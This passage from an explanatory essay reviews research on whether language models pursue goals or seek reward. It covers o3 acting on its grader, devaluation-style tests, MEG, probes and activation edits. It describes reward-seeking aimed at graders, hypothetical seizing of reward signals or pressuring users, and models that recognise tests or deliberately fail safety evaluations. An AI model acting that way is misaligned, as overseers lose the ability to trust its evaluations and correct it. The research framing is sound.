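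Other evidence from large models suggests that graders influence their behaviour even when the models don't mention them. In evaluations designed to reveal reward-seeking, two versions of o3 discussed the grader in 30% to 32% of runs but took a final action aimed at it in 39% to 42%. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's tests of Claude Fable 5, which found internal representations of the grader. When Anthropic's researchers weakened these representations, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell. This is closer to showing that a represented outcome controls behaviour, because the researchers altered the representation itself.

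### Looking ahead and caring about reward

A model can care about reward without planning, and vice versa. Another reader of *Physics of RL* raised this objection using the example of a health assistant whose reward depends on its user's heart rate, sleep and step count. The table lists four ways its training could go wrong.

| | Plans ahead | Does not plan ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Treats the reward process as something it can influence | Works out how to seize control of its reward signal | Tampers with the signal by chance, earns reward, and gradually tampers more |
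| Treats the reward process as fixed | Works out how to force the user to exercise all day | Puts slight pressure on the user by chance, earns reward, and gradually applies more |

The essay's toy model represents whether the assistant thinks about the process that scores it, but not how far ahead it looks, so it can't show that varied training favours foresight. Earlier in the discussion, the essay's author had contrasted actions that happen to earn high reward with reasoning about the grading process and acting on that reasoning. The reader objected to this contrast, which leaves out an assistant that plans carefully for a goal in the world and never considers its grader. Most research on human planning describes this kind of agent.

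The same distinction matters for interpreting the o3 experiment. It resembles the rat experiments in one important way, because the model's behaviour changed after it learned new facts and before it could be rewarded for acting on them. But Højmark and colleagues changed which action would win the grader's approval, not how much that approval was worth, so their test is closer to Dickinson's belief criterion than to devaluation. To test the desire criterion, researchers would need to make approval worthless, for example by convincing the model that nobody would score the run, and check whether the gap disappeared.

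Meeting the belief criterion wouldn't rule out a simpler explanation. Training could have taught o3 a general rule, "do whatever the grader prefers", which it applies to new preferences without predicting the consequences. A person who automatically obeys a manager would also change their behaviour on learning that the manager's preferences had changed. The transcripts in which o3 weighs its promise against its score suggest that it does more than follow such a rule, but Højmark and colleagues warn that written reasoning doesn't always determine the final action.

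The experiment also doesn't show why the model sides with the grader. It might value approval for its own sake, or it might want approval so that nobody retrains it and changes some other goal. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that the assumptions that make reward-seeking plausible also make a wider set of motives plausible, all of which lead to behaviour that training strengthens. In a discussion of *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a researcher who had studied o3's reasoning at the end of its capabilities training did not accept the common view that the model simply wanted reward, and concluded that "we can't tell what it is".

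### Varying the range of tasks by itself

The o3 results don't show whether breadth causes reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues compared versions from a single run, so the later ones had trained for longer, were more capable, and may have better understood that a grader was scoring them. Any of these could increase reward-seeking even on a narrow set of tasks. The toy model varies only the number of environments, but it is a simulation.

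*Physics of RL* proposes experiments on small language models that would connect the two. Researchers would first train a model to reason about reward in a known share of its attempts, in environments where such reasoning raises its score. They would then apply reinforcement learning in one environment at a time and measure how much the reasoning and the skills carry over to the others. Finally, they would train on progressively larger sets of environments. If the toy model is right, reward-seeking should need a smaller initial share to take over as the set grows.

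Such an experiment would need to keep total training the same, since a model that sees more environments could otherwise also get more practice. It would also need two sets of environments, one where the grader's scores always match the instructions and one where they sometimes don't. If variety alone produces reward-seeking, it should appear in both sets. If it appears only in the second, the main cause is likely to be flawed grading, and developers could reduce reward-seeking by correcting their graders without narrowing the range of tasks. Adding unfamiliar goals and layouts to the final test would show whether the same training also made the model plan.

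## How can goal-directedness be detected in a trained model?

When o3 adjusted its behavior to new beliefs about its grader, it could have been predicting the reward for each action or following a stored rule to do whatever the grader prefers. Most single tests can't distinguish between such explanations. An experimenter can rule out some of them by testing several different changes, because stored responses, stored predictions and plans fail under different conditions.

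### Four changes and four computations

The first three changes in the table come from experiments on rats and people. The fourth corresponds to putting people under time pressure or giving them something else to remember. Each cell gives the expected first choice of an agent that has learned about the change but hasn't yet acted on it. Stored responses include stored values. An agent with a hidden-phase rule, like Akam and colleagues' agent, estimates which phase the game is in and takes the action that goes with it.

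| Change | Stored response | Stored prediction | Hidden-phase rule | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The outcome loses its worth | Keeps acting | Stops at once | Stops only if the change signals a phase it knows | Stops at once |
| A step partway along the route leads somewhere else | Takes the old route | Takes the old route until it relearns the forecast | Switches only if the change signals a phase it knows | Switches at once |
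| The outcome arrives whether or not the agent acts | Keeps acting | Keeps acting until it relearns where waiting leads | Stops only if the change signals a phase it knows | Stops, if acting costs anything |
| Less time to think | Little change | Little change | Little change once it knows the phase | Worse choices, mainly on long routes |

The hidden-phase rule is the hardest alternative to exclude. An agent that met many kinds of change in training may have stored a good response to each, and would then look like a planner in the first three rows. The experimenter therefore needs to test changes for which the agent is unlikely to have a stored response, such as a new goal in a new layout.

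The last row is hard to interpret by itself, because any agent may do worse if it has no time to read a long description. It helps to keep the description the same length and vary how many steps ahead the agent has to look. If the agent is planning, less thinking time should hurt it more when it has to look further ahead.

### An agent that orders supplies

In *EVOKE*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a language-model agent at a shop's checkout page. The agent should place the order if its goal is to buy now, but go back to the basket if its goal is to revise the selection. They argue that ordinary training encourages habits because the agent usually sees each page with only one goal, so it can learn to place the order whenever it sees a checkout page.

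In simplified form, they write the value of an action a under goal g as:

J(a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) × u(s′, g)

T is the probability that the action leads from situation s to situation s′, and u is how useful s′ is for the goal. Changing the goal changes u but not T. Guo and colleagues trained agents to rank the same actions under several goals, keeping the page and history fixed. The agents improved at household tasks, web shopping and answering questions by searching, and did better in unfamiliar environments. But an agent could rank the actions correctly by storing one response for each pairing of page and goal, so a test for goal-directedness also has to change T.

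Suppose an office agent can buy printer cartridges from two suppliers, North and South. North is cheaper, and the agent nearly always chooses it. North's parcels go through a depot, which sends them on to the office. Before each run, the experimenter adds one new fact to the files the agent reads, without mentioning suppliers or telling the agent what to do:

- The office has given away its printer. The agent should stop ordering cartridges but go on ordering coffee.
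- The depot now sends all its parcels to another branch. An agent that plans should switch to South, while one with a stored forecast that North's parcels reach the office should stay with North.
- A maintenance contract will bring a new cartridge on Monday. Ordering one now gains nothing.

To test the effect of thinking time, the experimenter limits the agent's written reasoning to 0, 200 or 2,000 tokens and puts one or five depots between North and the office.

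The coffee orders are a control, like the second food in the rat experiments. If cartridge orders fall from 95% of runs to 25% once the printer is gone, and coffee orders fall from 95% to 90%, the drop specific to cartridges is 70 − 5 = 65 percentage points. A fall in total orders alone might only mean that the agent became more cautious after reading about a change at the office.

An agent that stays with North may have missed the news about the depot. The experimenter can check this by asking a separate copy of the agent where the depot's parcels go, because asking the same copy before it chooses would prompt it to think about the depot.

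The score should depend on what the agent orders, because its explanation may not match what produced the order. *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents* (2026) applies this rule strictly. The model has to answer with one of six action codes and gets no credit for a fluent explanation. The experimenters fix the correct code before the model responds and keep it out of the prompt.

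### Why a human-like score is weak evidence

Engineers can train a language model to predict human choices directly, and it can then match people's planning and habits equally well. So although it would be simpler to give a model the two-step task and see whether its choices look like a person's, a match would not show that the model itself plans.

Binz and colleagues built such a model, called Centaur. They further trained Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, on more than ten million human choices from 160 psychology experiments, written out as text. The training data included the two-step task as a story about spaceships, and Centaur predicted people's choices well in the magic-carpet version, which it had not seen. When Centaur played the game itself, its reliance on planning varied across runs much as it varies across people. Its internal activity also predicted players' brain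 activity better than the original Llama's did. Binz and colleagues presented Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of cognition.

Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, object to inferring human-like thinking from this fit. They gave five general-purpose language models instructions for the two-step task and a file of trial outcomes to consult, but did not train them on human choices. The measure of fit is the negative log-likelihood, the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the choice a person made. Lower values mean a better fit. The last column of the table converts each figure into a typical probability.

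| Model | Negative log-likelihood | Typical probability of the person's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur | 0.51 | 60% |
| Llama 4 Maverick, best of the five | 0.54 | 58% |
| DeepSeek-R1, worst of the five | 0.58 | 56% |
| Standard mixture of planning and stored values | 0.61 | 54% |
| Llama 3.1 without the extra training | 0.63 | 53% |
| Tossing a coin | 0.69 | 50% |

All five models fitted human behaviour better than the standard psychological model, although nobody had designed them to resemble human decision-making. However, four of the five fitted significantly worse than Centaur. When Da Pelo and colleagues removed the outcomes of the current trials from the file, the scores of the two models they retested rose to 0.669 and 0.688, almost as bad as random guessing. The comparison with Centaur is also rough, because they estimated each probability by running the same prompt 150 times,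 whereas Centaur's figures come directly from its output probabilities. Their experiment therefore doesn't show that Centaur's fit is easy to reproduce.

Their main argument doesn't depend on that experiment. Centaur's training rewarded it equally for predicting a habitual player's repetitions and a planner's switches. A good score therefore shows that Centaur learned what people tend to do, but not whether it plans to get treasure.

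Da Pelo and colleagues are too strict when they grade Centaur's mechanism. They give it no credit for model-based evaluation because it computes each choice in a single pass with no explicit table of transitions. The Sokoban networks had no explicit planner in their design either, and researchers had to examine the networks' internals to find the one they had learned.

People's choices are also an uncertain standard for planning. In *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) used the internal activity of language models to suggest additions to the standard model of human choice, which mixes planning with stored values. The additions included rule-like switching and a balance between planning and stored values that changes over time. They improved the fit to new players in two datasets, lowering a score that penalizes both poor fit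 and extra parameters from 268.8 to 262.5 in one and from 478.3 to 466.0 in the other. A language model could therefore choose more like people by picking up their switching rules, without planning more.

A model that resembles people in one task may not resemble them in another. The 2026 paper *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* includes a game about when to stick with a goal and when to switch. People completed 39 goals on average, as did Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model from Google, while Centaur completed 20.

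### How well does a goal predict behaviour?

Some researchers measure goal-directedness without comparing a system to people. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns Dennett's intentional stance into a formula, called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), for how well a goal predicts what a system does.

To calculate it, they first need to know what behaviour a goal predicts. An agent may pursue a goal competently or badly, so they consider every level of success the agent could have. For each level, they take the most random policy that achieves it, which avoids assuming anything about the agent beyond its goal and its competence. For a single decision between n options, the measure is:

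MEG = max over β of E[log p(d | s, β) − log(1/n)]

Here d is what the agent does in situation s, and E is the average over the agent's behaviour. The predicted probability p is proportional to exp(β × expected utility of d), so a larger β means a more competent agent. The second term is the score for guessing at random.

In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and walks towards it 80% of the time. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1. The best prediction also gives this an 80% probability, and its average score is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing scores −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always walks towards the cheese has the maximum MEG of 0.69, and one that moves at random has an MEG of 0.

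Multiplying all the rewards by the same number doesn't change the score, and an agent always scores 0 for a goal it can't affect. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is equally unlikely to be an accident. The maximum score grows with the number of decisions, so scores from tasks of different sizes aren't directly comparable.

The measure can work as a devaluation test only if the data include the devaluation. Suppose a mouse is ill half the time, and cheese is as bad for it when it is ill as it is good for it when it is healthy. The table compares a mouse that always approaches the cheese with one that approaches it when healthy and avoids it when ill.

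| Proposed goal | Always approaches | Approaches only when healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Get the cheese | 0.69 | 0 |
| Get the cheese when healthy, avoid it when ill | 0 | 0.69 |

If we watched the mice only while they were healthy, each would score 0.69 on both goals. Even with complete data, a mouse that plans and a mouse with a stored response for each situation get the same score if they make the same choices. MEG can show which goal fits an agent's behaviour, and how closely, but not how the agent computes its choices.

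### Does a model use the abilities it has?

An agent that tries hard at a task beyond its abilities would get a low MEG score. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate effort from ability by comparing a model's results with what it could have achieved:

GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

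Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Random choices give an average height of 15 cm, and the model's towers average 16.5 cm. It would average 17 cm if it measured the blocks as carefully as it does when measuring is its only task. Its score is its actual improvement over random choices divided by its possible improvement, or 1.5 / 2 = 0.75. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it fully uses the ability it has.

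Everitt and colleagues estimated each model's abilities from separate subtasks, then simulated how well it would do if it used them fully. They had four main tasks, each with three to five blocks:

- Build the tallest two-block tower. The model can measure a block as often as it likes, but each measurement contains random error.
- Divide blocks of known height into two towers as equal as possible, and state the answer.
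- Build those two towers, while 20% of actions go wrong at random and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia sometimes interrupt.
- Do the same without knowing the heights in advance.

The study tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most fell short of full goal-directedness on at least some tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. GPT-4o built towers almost perfectly when told which ones to build. When it also had to work out which towers to build, it did no better than other models, so its goal-directedness score was lower.

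The models fell short most clearly in measuring. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was the first step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and went ahead without them. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped somewhat, but it still performed well below its ability.

Like the volunteers who knew the transitions but didn't use them in their first choice, these models had abilities they didn't apply. A competing aim might explain this. Developers often train models to give short answers, and Everitt and colleagues point out that this could conflict with careful measurement. Their score measures only how well a model pursues the goal stated in the prompt, so a model that worked hard for some other goal could score low.

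A high score doesn't establish planning either. Everitt and colleagues also counted how many measurements a model took when nothing stopped it from continuing, and found that weaker models sometimes repeated the same action in a loop. They note that this count can't distinguish habit from deliberate persistence. They left out reasoning models, which often invented the environment's responses, so the results illustrate the method better than they describe current models.

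### Rotated grids and a useless key

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combined behavioural tests with probes. GPT-OSS-20B, a small open reasoning model from OpenAI, was given text maps of grids between 7 and 15 squares wide. The model could see the whole grid and had to reach a goal one step at a time. It chose worse moves as the grids grew and the walls became denser.

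The experimenters then mirrored the grids, rotated them 90 degrees, flipped them along the diagonal, or swapped the start and the goal. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference. The model was therefore not relying on a strong preference for one direction, unlike the agent that ran to the right-hand end of its levels.

Other grids contained a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the experimenters removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. Three-quarters of its wasted moves went towards the key. In grids with two equally short routes, one of which passed a useless key, it collected the key in 67% of runs. It also reached the goal slightly less often than in the same grids without a key (71% of runs compared with 76%).

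Removing the door is a version of the third change in the first table, because the key then no longer helps the model reach its goal. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, it usually chose moves for where they led but sometimes responded to the key itself.

To look for a map inside the model, researchers trained probes to identify what stood on each square from the model's activity just before and just after it wrote its reasoning. The best probe was right about 75% of the time before the reasoning and 60% after it. The probe located the model and the goal only roughly, though on average within two squares even on the largest grids.

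Other probes predicted the model's coming moves. They got the next move right 41.5% of the time using activity from before the reasoning, and 66.5% using activity from after it. But the probe using the earlier activity was better at predicting sequences of five or more moves, although it got all of the first five right in only 7.3% of cases. Random guessing would succeed in 0.1% of cases, but this is an easy baseline to beat because routes often continue in the same direction for several steps. The results suggest that reasoning turns a rough idea of the route into a decision about the next move.

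Arghal and colleagues also tested whether the model's mistakes made sense given its own picture of the grid. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the map they decoded from the model. Chance matches weaken this evidence. In an open grid, two of the four directions often lead towards the goal, so even a wrong map will make many moves look right. In the most maze-like grids, where usually only one move is right, the figure was 37%. Overall, the model's moves also fitted the real grid (about 87%) better than the decoded map (82.5%).

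### Is there anything objective to detect?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no test can measure goal-directedness objectively. They contend that a measure such as MEG shows only how well the researcher's chosen formal model fits a system.

Saying that a mouse in a maze wants cheese could mean several things. The mouse may want this piece, any piece, or just to stop being hungry. It may want cheese now but not tomorrow, or only if there are olives too. Every goal has more and less specific versions that predict the same behaviour in a given maze. Adding a second mouse makes the problem harder, because each mouse's best move may depend on what it expects the other to do, and the calculations soon become unmanageable.

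Rajcic and Søgaard argue that looking inside a system doesn't settle whether it is goal-directed. Two systems can pursue the same goal through quite different mechanisms, so a probe that works on one may fail on the other. A mouse could also reliably find cheese by searching for something yellow, with no representation of cheese. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two tasks, and found that a probe couldn't be used to identify which task a network had learned from its weights.

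That experiment has little bearing on the probes that Arghal and colleagues used. Networks can behave the same way with very different weights, but Arghal and colleagues read the activity of a single model during a task. Researchers have also used activity probes to find plans in Sokoban networks, and editing those plans changed the networks' behavior.

Experiments can also narrow down a vague goal. To find out whether the mouse is after cheese or yellow things, we can offer it white cheese and a yellow block. No series of tests will rule out every alternative description of the goal, but a researcher usually needs to rule out only the few that would lead to different behaviour in situations that matter. It matters whether the office agent wants the office to have a working printer or wants to complete orders, because only the second goal would make it buy a cartridge for a printer that is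 no longer there.

Rajcic and Søgaard discuss a more practical reply, that the measures are still useful tools even though goals may be hard to define in theory. They are open to this, as long as researchers state their assumptions and use the measures only where those assumptions are reasonable. They would rather watch how agents behave in realistic simulations, though they accept that a simulation may become outdated as people find new uses for AI.

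Their objection counts against treating goal-directedness as a single quantity that a system has under every description. It is a much weaker objection to the tests in the first table, because whether the office agent stops buying cartridges once the printer is gone doesn't depend on what we call its goal.

### Models that recognise the test

Unlike a rat, a language model may have read about devaluation tests and know what they are for. The office agent could notice that a sentence about a missing printer looks planted, infer that someone is checking whether it still orders cartridges, and stop ordering them for that reason. It would pass, and might even have planned to, but its goal would be to satisfy the tester. Some of the models that Højmark and colleagues studied recognised a planted conflict as a test.

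A model could also hide a goal or an ability. Arghal and colleagues warn that a model with unwanted goals could behave well, or deliberately fail a safety test, when doing so serves those goals. Repeating the same behavioural test would not expose such a model.

A model may recognise a well-known task, such as the two-step task, and repeat strategies it learned from the many papers that describe them. Giving the task a new story helps only if the model doesn't recognise the underlying structure. It is safer to place the change inside ordinary work, among many facts irrelevant to the choice.

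The experimenter can also vary how much the situation looks like a test while keeping the decision the same. Suppose cartridge orders drop by 65 points in an obviously artificial office and by 20 points in one built from real emails. Much of the 65-point drop would then be due to something other than the cartridge's lost value, and a likely cause is that the artificial office looks like a test. Equal drops would be reassuring but not conclusive, because the model might suspect a test in both offices or in neither.

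### What behaviour, probes and interventions can establish

If the office agent switches to South after it reads about the depot, the news affected its choice, which rules out a fixed preference for North. If the agent also switches with unfamiliar chains of depots, and does so less reliably when it has less time to think about a longer chain, planning becomes the most likely explanation. Behaviour alone still cannot rule out a stored rule that nobody has thought of.

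A probe could show whether the agent predicts, before it chooses, where North's parcels will go. The experimenter would train the probe on many suppliers and depots, then test it on new ones. The probe would also have to outperform one given only the text of the files, since otherwise it might be computing the destination itself. Success would show that the agent's activity contains the prediction, but not that the agent uses it.

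To show that, the experimenter has to change the prediction and see whether the choice changes too. They could edit the agent's activity so that the probe reads "office" instead of "other branch", and make random edits of the same strength for comparison. If only the targeted edits send the agent back to North, the prediction helps to control the choice.

A failed edit proves less than a successful one. Arghal and colleagues replaced parts of GPT-OSS-20B's activity with activity recorded on a grid where the goal or the model was in a different place. The model's moves changed only when they did this in every layer at once. Edits to a single layer had no effect, perhaps because the information is spread over many layers. But replacing every layer comes close to showing the model a different grid, so we learn little from the successful edits about how the model uses its map. The Sokoban edits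 were more informative because they changed a specific part of a plan and left the rest unchanged.

Even a precise edit to a prediction tests only the belief criterion. To test the desire criterion, the experimenter would also need to edit the agent's representation of the cartridge's value. The two edits should also interact. Where North's parcels go should affect the choice of supplier while the office needs a cartridge, but not once the printer has gone. An agent that had only learned to avoid North whenever a depot changed its route would have no reason to show this pattern.
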